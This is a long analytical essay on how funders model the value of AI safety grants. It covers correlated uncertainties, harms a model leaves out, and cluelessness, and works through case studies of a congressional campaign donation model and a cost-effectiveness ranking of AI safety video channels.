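Modellers reply that if a funder never writes down its guesses, nobody can find out which ones were wrong. Eight months after Karnofsky's essay, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 for it. Hits alone give slow feedback. The Long-Term Future Fund made 34 grants in 2020. If 2% of such grants are hits, a fund making that many a year has an even chance of having none in a given year, and in that year it would look no better than a fund with terrible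 judgement.

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had reviewed how the fund's grants turned out. He found the reasoning behind some of the grants opaque. He judged 11 of 23 to be at least as successful as expected. However, write-ups like Turner's gave no probability of success, so he largely had to decide what to expect.

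Some of the reasoning in the 2019 write-ups would be hard to check. One manager recommended three grants of $30,000 in almost the same words, saying that the applicant's research directions were promising and that the manager learned a lot about AI safety in every conversation with them. One of the three applicants had co-founded a company with the manager, as the write-up disclosed. The manager may have been right about all three, and researchers at another institute were going to assess the results. But an outsider who disagreed with the recommendations would have found few specific claims to dispute.

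Funders can record testable predictions without modelling a grant's whole value. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, found that Longview Philanthropy had no standard measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed funding bar. Longview ranked its options informally, which Townsend came to think might be right for a funder making relatively few grants. For some grants, Longview forecast specific results. Townsend compared one set of forecasts with public information and found that the funded organisation had done at least as well as predicted. By then, though, Longview was checking its forecasts only when it renewed a grant.

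Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed with much of the modellers' complaint. Zhang wrote in 2023 that funders should have detailed estimates of what their grants are worth and review the results carefully afterwards, but that they didn't because "we aren't very competent."

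## The case for distrusting the numbers

Zhang assumes that more competent funders would produce useful estimates, but some critics doubt this. They agree that a funder has to choose between grants, but they think the modelled value of a single AI safety grant depends mostly on assumptions that nobody can test. A careful modeller can fix only some of the problems they point to.

### Inputs that move together

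Many grant models draw each uncertain input independently, which assumes that learning one guess was too low gives no reason to revise the others. That assumption is implausible for AI safety. If advanced AI turns out to be easier to control than expected, a research project is more likely to work, and its results are more likely to prevent a disaster.

Ignoring such links can change the answer greatly. Suppose a model multiplies three lognormal factors, each with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in log base 10, so that each has a 90% interval from about 0.15 to 6.6. The formula for the mean, the median times *e*^(σ²/2), uses natural logarithms, so the modeller multiplies 0.5 by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, to get σ = 1.151 for each factor.

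- If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add up. The product has σ² = 3 × 1.151² = 3.98, and its mean is *e*^1.99, or about 7 times the median.
- If the factors move together perfectly, the standard deviations add up instead. The product has σ = 3 × 1.151 = 3.45 and σ² = 11.9, and its mean is *e*^5.96, or about 390 times the median.

The median is 1 in both cases, and each factor has the same range as before. Even a modest correlation makes a difference:

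| Correlation between the logarithms of each pair | Mean as a multiple of the median | Chance that the true value reaches the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 53 | 8% |
| 1 | 390 | 4% |

With perfect correlation, half of the mean comes from outcomes with a combined probability of about 1 in 3,600. About three in four simulations of 1,000 draws would contain none of these outcomes, so their estimates of the mean would be far too low.

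Modellers reply that they can include the common cause in the model. The invented $100,000 grant has a 20% chance of success, would cut risk by 0.01 basis points if it succeeded, and has a 50% counterfactual share. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, the project has a 35% chance of success, and success cuts risk by 0.018 basis points. If it is hard, the figures are 5% and 0.002. The averages are still 20% and 0.01, but the cost falls from $100 million to about $63 million per basis point, because the higher chance of success and the larger risk reduction occur together. But promising research also attracts other funders. If that makes the counterfactual share 25% in the easy case and 75% in the hard one, the cost rises to about $121 million.

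Correlation can also make a result less uncertain. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, by Sempere, divides the AI safety community's total cost by the risk it has reduced. A larger community would cost more, but would probably also have reduced more risk. If all the inputs are lognormal, a correlation of 0.5 between the community's size and its effect narrows the 90% interval for the cost per basis point from a factor of over 600 to a factor of about 120. Nobody has data for measuring such correlations, so modellers can at best try several and publish the results.

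### Harm that the formula leaves out

Every factor in the basic formula is zero or higher, so the formula cannot give a harmful grant a value below zero. It may even rank such a grant near the top, because a modeller will probably enter a large benefit for any project with a lot of influence over how AI develops.

Sempere worries that early AI safety work helped to start today's AI companies. The rationality community, an online movement that took AI risk seriously early on, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their success attracted imitators that Sempere considers more amoral, such as Mistral, Inflection AI and the makers of Stable Diffusion. Investors can learn from warnings about AI risk how powerful AI could be, and they can keep the profits while everyone shares the risk. Even so, Sempere's model of the safety community counts only its benefits, on the grounds that technical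 safety research is relatively harmless.

This harm is as hard to estimate as the benefits. Other people might have founded similar companies a year or two later, and the founders' early interest in safety may have made their companies more careful than those later ones would have been.

A similar dispute concerns the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017, in a deal that also involved Karnofsky joining OpenAI's board. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* argues that the grant helped OpenAI present its product as safe and that the relationship led people to take jobs there. Fowler thinks the grant did substantial harm in expectation if it also brought forward advanced AI. But he could not find the data to estimate confidently what OpenAI was worth at the time, which would help show how much difference the money made. A model that counted only influence over safety at OpenAI would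 have given the grant a higher value the more important OpenAI was expected to become, but the harm Fowler describes would also have grown with OpenAI's importance.

Adding a term for harm to the model lets us calculate how much harm would offset the expected benefit. If one success in ten increases risk, its harm must be nine times the usual benefit to cancel out the other nine. Harm that large is hard to imagine for most grants to individual researchers, but less so for a grant to an AI company.

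Sempere suggests three ways to handle the danger. Funders could support only work that seems unlikely to do harm, such as interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models. They could accept that some grants will do harm and include that harm in the expected value. Or they could decide that the damage is already done, since AI no longer needs safety researchers to draw attention to it. The third argument is convincing for grants that merely raise awareness of AI, but not for projects that might directly make AI more capable.

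### Guesses with decimal places

A simulation calculates what a set of guesses implies when combined. With enough draws, the third digit of the result stops changing, but more draws reduce only the error from random sampling. If the guesses are wrong, the simulation converges on the wrong answer.

Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated the chance that Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, would lose by less than one percentage point. Neyman simulated the vote shares of three candidates and everyone else combined, using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of percentages that add up to 100. Neyman chose its four parameters (3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5) to match the expected vote shares and to give what felt like the right amount of uncertainty. Bores lost by less than a point in about 1.45% of the simulations.

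Neyman reported that reasonable changes to the parameters made little difference, which is roughly right. Doubling all four expresses more confidence in the same expected votes and raises the result to a little under 2%. Halving all four lowers it to a little over 1%. The 1.45% is therefore a decent estimate if the expected vote shares are right, although "between 1% and 2%" would describe it better. Neyman's cruder guess about advertising costs could matter more. A quick search suggested that television advertising cost ten times as much in New York as elsewhere. Neyman assumed that the campaign would use other kinds of advertising and chose a factor of two, warning that this could be significantly off.

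Guesses about the value of reducing existential risk vary far more. In 2021, somebody asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how much money people would trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. In Sempere's list of the answers, Zhang's was $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Another user said $3.5 billion, based on the lives of people alive today. Sempere's own answer was upwards of $70 billion, at least 70 times Zhang's.

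Sempere later concluded that people had been answering different questions. Some had estimated what the reduction in risk was worth, and others what a funder should expect to pay for it. He compares this to buying headphones. Good ones are worth at least $6,000 to him, but he can get an excellent pair for less than $500, so he shouldn't pay $6,000. He could find this confusion only because people had written down their numbers and reasons.

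But mistakes also go unnoticed in written estimates. The same piece cites a model in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% means 0.6 percentage points, that is 60 basis points, and each costs $133 million to $333 million, about 80 times the piece's figure.

One participant in a forum exchange collected in *All of Nathan Young's Comments + Replies* favoured making up statistics and being clear about it. Another was sympathetic but pointed out that people are reluctant to write down very small probabilities, even though many real ones are very small. If a speculative grant has a one in 10,000 chance of success and the modeller enters 1% because they are reluctant to go lower, the model overstates the grant's value a hundredfold.

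### Missing steps and missing routes

Overestimating one probability in a chain can make the final estimate far too high. Karnofsky discusses an example in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that would make it worthwhile to pay for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of reviving it later. He gave each condition a probability of 50% to 80%, which puts the chance that all ten hold between 0.1% and 11%. If one condition's true probability is one in 100,000, that chance falls below one in 700,000, even with the other nine at 80%. Leaving out a condition inflates the estimate in the same way.

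Splitting a probability into steps can also make a project look worse than it is, if the estimate leaves out other ways the project could help. Suppose a research result reduces risk only if six things happen, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all six is about 12%. But the project might also help by training a good researcher or by giving a government an idea it can use. If each of these has an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one of the three routes works is 29%. Alex Turner's grant was a case like this, because Habryka saw more promise in Turner's development as a researcher than in the research itself. The 12% could also be too high, because if the estimate omits a necessary seventh step with a 10% chance, the chance of success by that route is only 1.2%.

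Karnofsky expected overestimates to be more common than underestimates, because people tend to forget obstacles. That seems likely when an applicant describes the path to success. A sceptical reviewer who keeps asking what else has to go right may underestimate instead. A modeller can catch some errors of both kinds by comparing the final probability with the base rate for similar projects, but research agendas without close precedents have no good base rate.

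### When expected value has no sign

So far the sceptic has disputed particular numbers. A more philosophical argument is that for some effects of a grant, no single number is right even as a guess. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* starts from the countless unforeseeable effects of any action. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children are conceived, and everything those children and their descendants later do. These effects do not shrink with time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out exactly.

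Greaves thinks people can usually ignore these long-run effects anyway. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects will not.

A harder case arises when people have substantial reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves uses malaria nets as an example. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetric, so nothing justifies treating them as 50–50. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and suggests that a rational person may have to hold a set of probabilities, including every one that the evidence does not rule out.

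Funders could face the same problem with AI grants. Suppose the invented project, if it succeeds, either cuts risk by 0.01 basis points or raises it by the same amount by helping companies build powerful AI sooner. If *p* is the chance that success is harmful, the grant's expected effect is to reduce risk by 0.001 × (1 − 2*p*) basis points. With *p* at 30%, the grant reduces risk by 0.0004 basis points, at a cost of $250 million per basis point. With *p* at 60%, it increases risk by 0.0002 basis points. If funders cannot tell from the evidence where in that range *p* lies, the expected value has no definite sign.

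Philosophers disagree about what a person should do then. Under the most liberal rule Greaves considers, an action is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so both funding the project and refusing it are acceptable. Under her strictest rule, an action is unacceptable if any alternative is better on even one of those probabilities, so neither choice is acceptable. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) applies the liberal rule, also called the maximality rule, to charity in general and finds that it conflicts with many of the rankings effective altruists have proposed.

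Orthodox Bayesians reply that a rational person must settle on one probability, by whatever means, and then maximise expected value. Greaves accepts that this may ultimately be correct. It suits a funder with a deadline, but it does not make the chosen probability any less arbitrary. For the invented project, a modeller who picks 45% gets a cost of $1 billion per basis point, while one who picks 55% should pay to have the project stopped.

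Friederich (2025) notes in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* that Greaves also proposed focusing on projects aimed at the long term from the start. This could help a donor who worries about the side effects of malaria nets. It helps less with AI safety grants, which already aim at the long term and can still have the opposite of their intended effect.

A related worry is whether humanity's survival would be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that people may have no idea whether the distant future will contain more good than bad. It cites psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' political forecasts were little better than chance five years ahead, while some arguments for reducing existential risk assume that life will be good for a billion years. In the strongest version of this view, the expected value of the distant future is zero, so preventing extinction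 is valuable only because it saves the people who would be killed. The paper concludes that some global health charities would then do more good per dollar than preventing extinction.

That conclusion depends on what it costs to reduce the risk. Cutting the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 800,000 of today's roughly 8 billion people in expectation. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, a funder could pay up to $4 billion per basis point before the charity became the better choice. The invented grant costs far less than that per basis point in every version where it cannot do harm. The zero in the argument also depends on treating good and bad futures as equally likely, and Greaves argues that ignorance of this kind does not justify equal probabilities.

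### One long chain or many partial views

Karnofsky proposes limiting how much any uncertain calculation can affect a decision. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* describes two ways of combining the same information. A sequence thinker builds a single model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the result. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several angles, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar organisations, and weights each one by how well it would hold up to further investigation.

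He imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that researches space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates the value of each, then adjusts for doubts. She halves the vaccine estimate twice. She cuts the space estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer vaccines, and by another 95% because charities like the first have a better record. These cuts shrink the space estimate 2,000 times as much as the vaccine estimate. But if the space estimate was originally a million times higher, it is still 500 times higher after the cuts. The cluster thinker would count the calculation as one weak point in favour of space and choose vaccines.

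Karnofsky expects cluster thinking to produce better decisions for several reasons. Successful forecasting systems tend to combine several models and limit the influence of any one. If one part of such a system gave an answer ten billion times as large as the others, its designers would look for a bug. Expert opinion may also reflect arguments that the modeller has not thought of. And someone whose judgement is impaired, by drink for example, is safer sticking to normal behaviour than using that same judgement to correct their calculations. Karnofsky also thought that sequence thinking made people too comfortable with doing obvious harm now for a speculative benefit later.

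A modeller can answer that limiting large numbers is arbitrary. If one project is a thousand times as valuable as another, treating it as only slightly better wastes money. Karnofsky admitted that the method could give strange results. It is also in some tension with his later case for hits-based giving, in which a small chance of an enormous success can justify a grant. A funder who strictly limited the weight of speculative arguments twenty years ago would probably not have funded AI safety.

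Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces original ideas and lets other people examine the reasoning. He had at first dismissed some arguments about global catastrophic risks as naive, but changed his mind when he saw how much work had gone into them. He therefore recommended sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for making the final choice. Under this approach, a grantmaker can use a detailed model of an AI grant, provided they also consider evidence from outside it.

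The two methods became an issue again in 2025, in a forum exchange about Neyman's analysis of the Bores campaign. One critic welcomed the analysis and wanted more people to produce such work, but objected to giving cost-effectiveness estimates a prominent place in the community's decisions. The critic thought this usually leads a community to choose naively, taking whatever action has the best calculated result and neglecting important questions outside the calculation. For example, a model of a campaign donation might count votes but omit the effect on AI safety's reputation if its donors become known for backing one side. A modeller could include that effect, and the critic accepted that people producing estimates could avoid this mistake if they took care.

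Another participant suspected that the critic really disagreed with Neyman's view of the world, and that the method was not to blame. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) praised the analysis, called for more people to check each other's estimates, and checked this one. Such checks can find wrong numbers and faulty arithmetic. But to find a missing consideration, a reviewer has to think about the decision without starting from the model, and may need to know the people and politics involved.

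## Published models of single funding decisions and what followed

Very few people have published a model of a single funding decision on AI risk. The two most detailed models date from autumn 2025. One estimates the value of donating to a congressional campaign, and the other ranks video channels about AI safety. Only the campaign has had a clear result.

Earlier attempts dealt with whole organisations. In 2017 the Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer group with £10,000 to give away, built models of several candidates, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety research groups. It gave the money to 80,000 Hours, a charity that offers career advice. In 2021 Sempere evaluated several organisations that work on humanity's long-term future. He listed the questions an estimate of each one's impact would have to answer and guessed at some of the answers,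 but did not produce figures that could rank the organisations.

### The price of one percentage point

Alex Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers of the largest AI models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. On October 20, 2025, he announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan, in a district so Democratic that the party's primary decides the seat. The same day, Neyman published a model of donating to his campaign. It covers personal donations, which the law caps at $7,000 per donor, rather than a grant from a fund, but it has the same main parts as a grant model.

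Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning. The favourite was Micah Lasher, another state legislator and a former aide to the retiring congressman. In Neyman's model, extra votes matter only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly. The cost of raising his chance of winning by one percentage point follows in four steps:

1. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes, so 1,000 votes is 1.1% of the total. The simulated 1.45% chance of losing by less than one percentage point is therefore equivalent to a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes.
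2. At $300 per additional vote, 1,000 votes cost $300,000. They would raise his chance of winning by 1.6 points, so one point costs about $190,000.
3. Early money helps a candidate win endorsements and may keep rivals out of the race. Neyman valued a dollar given on the first day at 2.5 times a dollar given in 2026, which lowers the cost to about $75,000 per point.
4. A successful fundraiser may provoke opponents to spend more. Neyman took off 10% of the benefit for this, which raises the cost to about $85,000.

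For donations made later in 2025, the bonus in step 3 falls from 2.5 to 2 and the cost rises to about $105,000.

Neyman estimated the 10% in step 4 by considering what would happen if Bores raised an extra $1 million on the first day. He thought there was an 80% chance that a super PAC backed by AI investors would oppose Bores anyway and would spend $300,000 more in response to the extra million. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with a candidate.) He saw a further 5% chance that the extra million would cause the group to oppose Bores when it otherwise would not have, and that it would spend about $2 million. Neyman valued each dollar the group spent at a quarter of a dollar donated early to Bores. The expected opposition spending therefore offsets $60,000 in the first case and $25,000 in the second, or 8.5% of the million, which Neyman rounded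 up to 10%.

The figure of $300 per vote has a much weaker basis. Neyman started from $100, a figure based on intuition and on numbers that experts mention casually, and tripled it because the race would be well funded and advertising in New York is expensive. The multiplier for early money is based on estimates from political operatives, who usually put it at two to four. Neyman stayed near the bottom of that range because operatives benefit when donors feel rushed.

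### The value of a win

To estimate how much a win would reduce existential risk, Neyman multiplied four more numbers:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference in existential risk between generally wise and generally unwise US decisions on AI | 5 percentage points |
| Congress's share of those decisions, weighted by importance | 10% |
| Improvement in Congress's handling of AI with Bores as a member | 2% |
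| Multiplier for his influence outside Congress | 2 |

The product is 0.02%, or two basis points. If $85,000 raises the chance of a win worth two basis points by one percentage point, the cost is $85,000 ÷ (0.01 × 2), or $4.25 million per basis point. At $105,000, it is $5.25 million. Both figures are slightly below the $5.4 million at which Sempere thinks a funder should give eagerly, and one reader pointed out that they were far below the $100 million sometimes suggested as a bar.

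All four inputs are personal judgements. If the 90% range for each of the three percentages runs from a third of Neyman's figure to three times it, and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the cost is about $0.6 million to $28 million per basis point, even with the $85,000 treated as exact.

The weakest estimate is probably that Bores would have 2% of Congress's influence. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share would be about 0.2%, and Neyman gave Bores more than ten times that. Neyman argued that Bores might be the only member to make AI safety a priority and understand it well, so others would listen to him. He might, for example, get money for safety research into one of the large spending bills. Neyman put the expected value of that possibility at around $50 million a year.

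The multiplier of 2 is also hard to defend. Neyman estimated that if Bores won, he would have a 4% chance of later reaching the cabinet, a 2% chance of becoming a governor and a 0.2% chance of becoming president. For those offices alone to double the value of a win, they would have to be worth, on average, about 16 times as much as the House seat. That is possible if, say, a commerce secretary oversaw AI companies during a crisis. Neyman also hoped that a win would encourage other legislators to stand up to the industry, which could account for some of the doubling.

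The third row has no entry for Lasher, the rival who would otherwise take the seat, even though the gain from electing Bores was the difference between the two men. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and when a reporter asked Bores about policy differences between them, he could not name one. Bores could well have been better for AI safety still, since a co-sponsor may give the subject much less time than its main champion. One reader also worried that electing Bores could do more harm than good. Bores had presented AI safety rules as good for innovation, and the reader feared that he would oppose a ban on developing the most advanced AI more firmly than an average Democrat would.

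Neyman did include one possible harm. Because political donations are public, a future administration might refuse to hire people who had given to Democrats. For a technical researcher, Neyman guessed a 50% chance of such an administration and a 20% chance that the donation would then prevent the researcher from being hired, or 10% overall. Let *p* be the chance that the researcher will want a government job, and *r* the value of having the researcher in government as a fraction of the value of a Bores win. The expected harm is then 0.1 × *p* × *r* of the value of a win. Neyman put the benefit of giving $7,000 to Bores, and similar amounts to the best candidates in later races, at 0.2% of that value. Donating is therefore worthwhile if *p* × *r* is below 2%. Neyman thought *p* × *r* was at most 0.3% for a typical technical researcher, but considered the decision close for people who work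 on AI policy.

### Dickens's check

Neyman documented his model well enough for a stranger to rebuild it, although Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores, had long suspected that advocates of political giving were "pulling numbers out of poorly-documented models". Dickens rebuilt Neyman's model in Squiggle in November 2025 and found its structure very reasonable. His main complaint was that Neyman used single numbers, so he replaced most of them with ranges.

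Dickens used Neyman's simpler model of the vote, in which the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points. The chance of a margin below one point is then 1 in 30. Multiplying by a two-thirds chance that Bores finishes in the top two and a one-half chance that, if so, he loses gives 1 in 90, or 1.1%. With Neyman's other inputs unchanged, this raises the cost of a percentage point on the first day from $85,000 to about $108,000, so the choice of vote model matters little.

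The cost per vote matters far more. In 15 minutes of searching, Dickens found two studies. One estimated the cost at $145, based on general elections from 1990 to 2000. In the other, mailing 12 households produced one additional vote, which would make votes implausibly cheap. He kept $300 as reasonable, but his 50% range spanned a factor of ten, and he thought another five to ten hours of research would produce a better number. He called the opposition discount and the bonus for early money "completely made up", and suspected that 10% was too low for the discount.

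Neyman gave a 50% range of about $40,000 to $170,000 for the cost of a percentage point. Dickens got $36,000 to $380,000. As with the invented grant, the wider range makes the donation look better. If both ranges are lognormal, averaging the effect per dollar gives a cost of about $46,000 per point for Neyman's range and $25,000 for Dickens's. The second figure depends heavily on the chance that votes are extremely cheap, which few campaign managers would believe. A donor would do better to spend the extra hours researching the cost of a vote than to rely on that average.

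Dickens independently checked only the chance of winning, which is the part of the model with some data behind it. He left out the step from a win to lower existential risk, which rests on judgement and which he considered much harder to estimate and more important.

In December, Neyman made the larger claim that giving to Bores that month was about 25 times as good as giving to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing AI from taking control, Neyman guessed about 10 times. The figures differ because Neyman thinks most of the value lies in futures that go extremely well, which avoiding a takeover does not guarantee. Neyman puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 75% and, if it is avoided, the chance of such a future at only 20%. On these numbers, raising the 20% by one point is worth 3.75 times as much as raising the 75% by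 one point. Neyman thought Bores's competence and honesty would help raise both chances.

Neyman's note gives no calculation for either multiple. The smaller one, combined with the October model, implies that the standard charities spend about $50 million to reduce risk by one basis point. Sempere's estimate for the AI safety community as a whole was about $7 million per basis point. If Sempere is right, donating to Bores was only slightly better than funding an average safety project. So the claim that it was ten times better depends as much on a low estimate of what the alternatives achieve as on the election model.

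### Six months later

By April 2026, Leading the Future, the super PAC that Neyman had expected, had made Bores its main target and spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against him. Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) raised the estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30%, in line with prediction markets. Neyman thought the attacks had helped Bores by attracting sympathetic national coverage. If so, the 10% adjustment for provoking opponents may have had the wrong sign.

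Neyman now estimated that $3,500, the most one person could give for the primary, would win about five votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. That is $700 per vote, and a little under $350,000 per percentage point, about four times the October figure. When a reader asked about the gap, Neyman explained that Bores and outside groups had raised more than expected, so each additional dollar had less effect, and that the last fundraising report before the vote had already passed, so new money could no longer help him win endorsements. A closer race partly offset these effects.

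If a win was still worth two basis points, the cost had risen to about $17 million per basis point. Neyman now thought a win was worth more than two basis points, and still rated the campaign well above any other donation then available. But the model's estimate had changed fourfold in six months, and a funder who approved a large grant based on the October figure and paid it in April would have got much less than expected.

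The model also valued a loss by Bores at zero, which left out a danger Neyman had mentioned in October. Neyman thought Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, so that other politicians would avoid AI regulation for fear of the same treatment. If so, a narrow loss could do harm, and a donation that made Bores more prominent without getting him elected might add to that harm.

### The primary and what it tested

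Bores lost to Lasher on June 23, 2026. With 87% of the ballots counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores 35% (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). The final count was 41,940 to 37,637, a margin of 4,303 votes, or four percentage points. Lasher won the general election in November.

A single loss is very weak evidence against a 20% forecast, because the forecast gave a loss an 80% probability. Suppose a critic had put Bores's chance of winning at 5%. A loss was 95% likely on the critic's estimate and 80% likely on Neyman's, so somebody who had thought the two estimates equally plausible should now give the critic's a probability of 54%. It would take 14 losses in a row by similar candidates to favour the critic by ten to one, while a single win would have favoured Neyman by four to one.

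Neyman made another forecast that week that also came true. Neyman considered the second-best donation to be one to Scott Wiener, a California state senator who was running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress before she had said whether she would retire. Neyman put the chance of her retiring at 60%, and two weeks later she announced that she would. Two forecasts are too few to judge Neyman's accuracy.

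The margin of Bores's loss is more informative than the loss itself. In October, Neyman had expected Lasher to get about 35% of the vote and Bores 25%. Bores did about ten points better than that, which is within one standard deviation (13 points) of the model's forecast. The race was competitive, which supports the assumption that additional votes had some chance of changing the result. But no individual donor came close to changing it. Closing the gap would have cost $1.3 million even at $300 per vote, and $3 million at April's $700.

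The result also does not show how much an additional vote cost. Bores's campaign had raised about $3.7 million by early June, and groups partly funded by the AI company Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him, according to Newsday. Together, that is about $360 per vote he received. Many of those people would have voted for him anyway, and later advertising usually persuades fewer people, so an additional vote probably cost more than $360. This fits April's figure better than October's. Neyman had expected outside money against Bores, but the October model did not account for this much outside money supporting him.

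Commentators disagreed that Bores's defeat would frighten other politicians. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) argued that the result was no simple victory for the industry's money and would not make future candidates avoid the issue. The Information called it a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future, because the attacks had turned a local primary into national news about AI. In a *Scaling Laws* interview with two legal scholars (Frazier, Bores and Rozenshtein, 2026), Bores discussed what voters told him about AI and how millions in outside spending changed the race. If the commentators are right, the campaign may have done some good even though he lost. The model included neither that benefit nor the risk that a loss would scare other politicians.

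The figure of 1 in 5,000 remains untested. A win by Bores would not have tested it either, although his record in Congress would have given some evidence about the 2%.

### A price for watching videos

The video ranking avoids that problem by stopping earlier. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to find out how much attention a dollar buys. Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, did most of the analysis. The aim was to create units for AI safety like those that global health charities use, and videos were a convenient place to start because anyone can see how many people watch them. The formula is:

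*quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment*

The first three factors give the total time people spent watching. Where creators did not supply their own data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched a third of each video. The other three are judgements:

- **Audience** is 1 for a randomly chosen person and higher for people with more influence, usually between 1 and 10. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
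- **Fidelity** measures how well a video conveys an important message. The average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety, scores 1. A video scores 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of his.
- **Alignment** runs from 1, for the message that the evaluator most wants to spread, to −1 for its opposite, so a harmful video gets a negative score.

Dividing the result by the cost gives a score per dollar. Abramovitch counted the creators' time at market rates, even if they were unpaid, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

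| Channel | Cost in the analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Species | $200,000, half of it for the creator's time | Among the best |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, minus $500,000 in revenue | Among the best |
| Robert Miles | About $1 million over ten years | 31.6 million minutes watched, before quality adjustment |
| Rational Animations | About $4.4 million | Eighth, despite having the most views |
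| Michaël Trazzi's short clips | $24,000, which Trazzi corrected to $8,000 | 18 per dollar, or 389 with Trazzi's corrections |

Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, Abramovitch estimated that paying people the average global wage to watch would produce 10 minutes per dollar, promoting existing videos on YouTube about 8, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 24 after adjusting for its richer audience.

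Much of the channels' advantage comes from the judged weights. Miles's videos got about 32 minutes of viewing per dollar, three to four times as much as paid promotion. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, partly because several people said the videos had led them to careers in AI safety. With full marks for alignment, the score is about 380 per dollar, but it would be about 126 with the weight of 4 he gave Rational Animations' audience. Trazzi suspected that people in the field named Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and appears on camera. Those people also already worked in or near AI safety, so their answers are weak evidence of how many other viewers he influenced.

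Some of the data were wrong. Trazzi's corrections multiplied one score by more than 20, because the clips had cost a third of the listed amount and the estimate of viewing time was far too low. Trazzi also found that the analysis had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, when the podcast had about a million and most of the rest belonged to short films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Viewers of Trazzi's most popular podcasts watched about 12% of them, not 33%. Trazzi had an interest in a better score, but these were errors of fact that other people could check. Trazzi had offered to help with a draft and suggested delaying publication, but Abramovitch had declined.

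### Minutes watched and actions taken

The deeper dispute was about whether viewing time is worth paying for. The main example in Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) is a video by Siliconversations, a small channel that was not in the ranking. The video urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI risk, and it led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Trazzi understood from people involved that a Rational Animations video with a similar appeal had produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. If it produced fewer than 2,000, its rate per view was less than a seventeenth as high.

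Dickens raised the related objection that the hundredth minute somebody watches probably matters much less than the first. The formula gives the same score to 100 people who watch one minute each and to one person who watches for 100 minutes. If the effect on a viewer grew with the square root of the time watched, the total effect on the 100 people would be ten times the effect on the one person.

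Abramovitch replied that any such decline was too small to make the linear formula badly wrong, and that the effect might go the other way, since few people change their lives because of a one-minute clip but some do after a long podcast or a book. The analysis counted the minutes people watched, so creators could not raise their scores just by making longer videos. Abramovitch said the real aim was to get people to think and act, for example by changing careers, protesting or writing to the government.

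The reply is a fair answer to Dickens, since nobody had shown which way the effect goes, but a weaker answer to Trazzi. If the aim is action, minutes are useful only for predicting it, and the two email campaigns suggest that they predict it badly when one video makes a direct appeal and another mostly explains. A ranking by emails would also be incomplete, because it would miss videos that, as Trazzi conceded, are the first step towards a career change that takes years.

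Trazzi proposed multiplying views, instead of minutes, by the quality weights and the share of viewers who take the requested action, and then adding weights for neglectedness and originality. The last two weights would give evaluators more to disagree about, but the share of viewers who act can be measured. ControlAI, the campaign group whose tool viewers used to send emails, could report how many emails came from each video, and 80,000 Hours could do the same for visits to its career pages.

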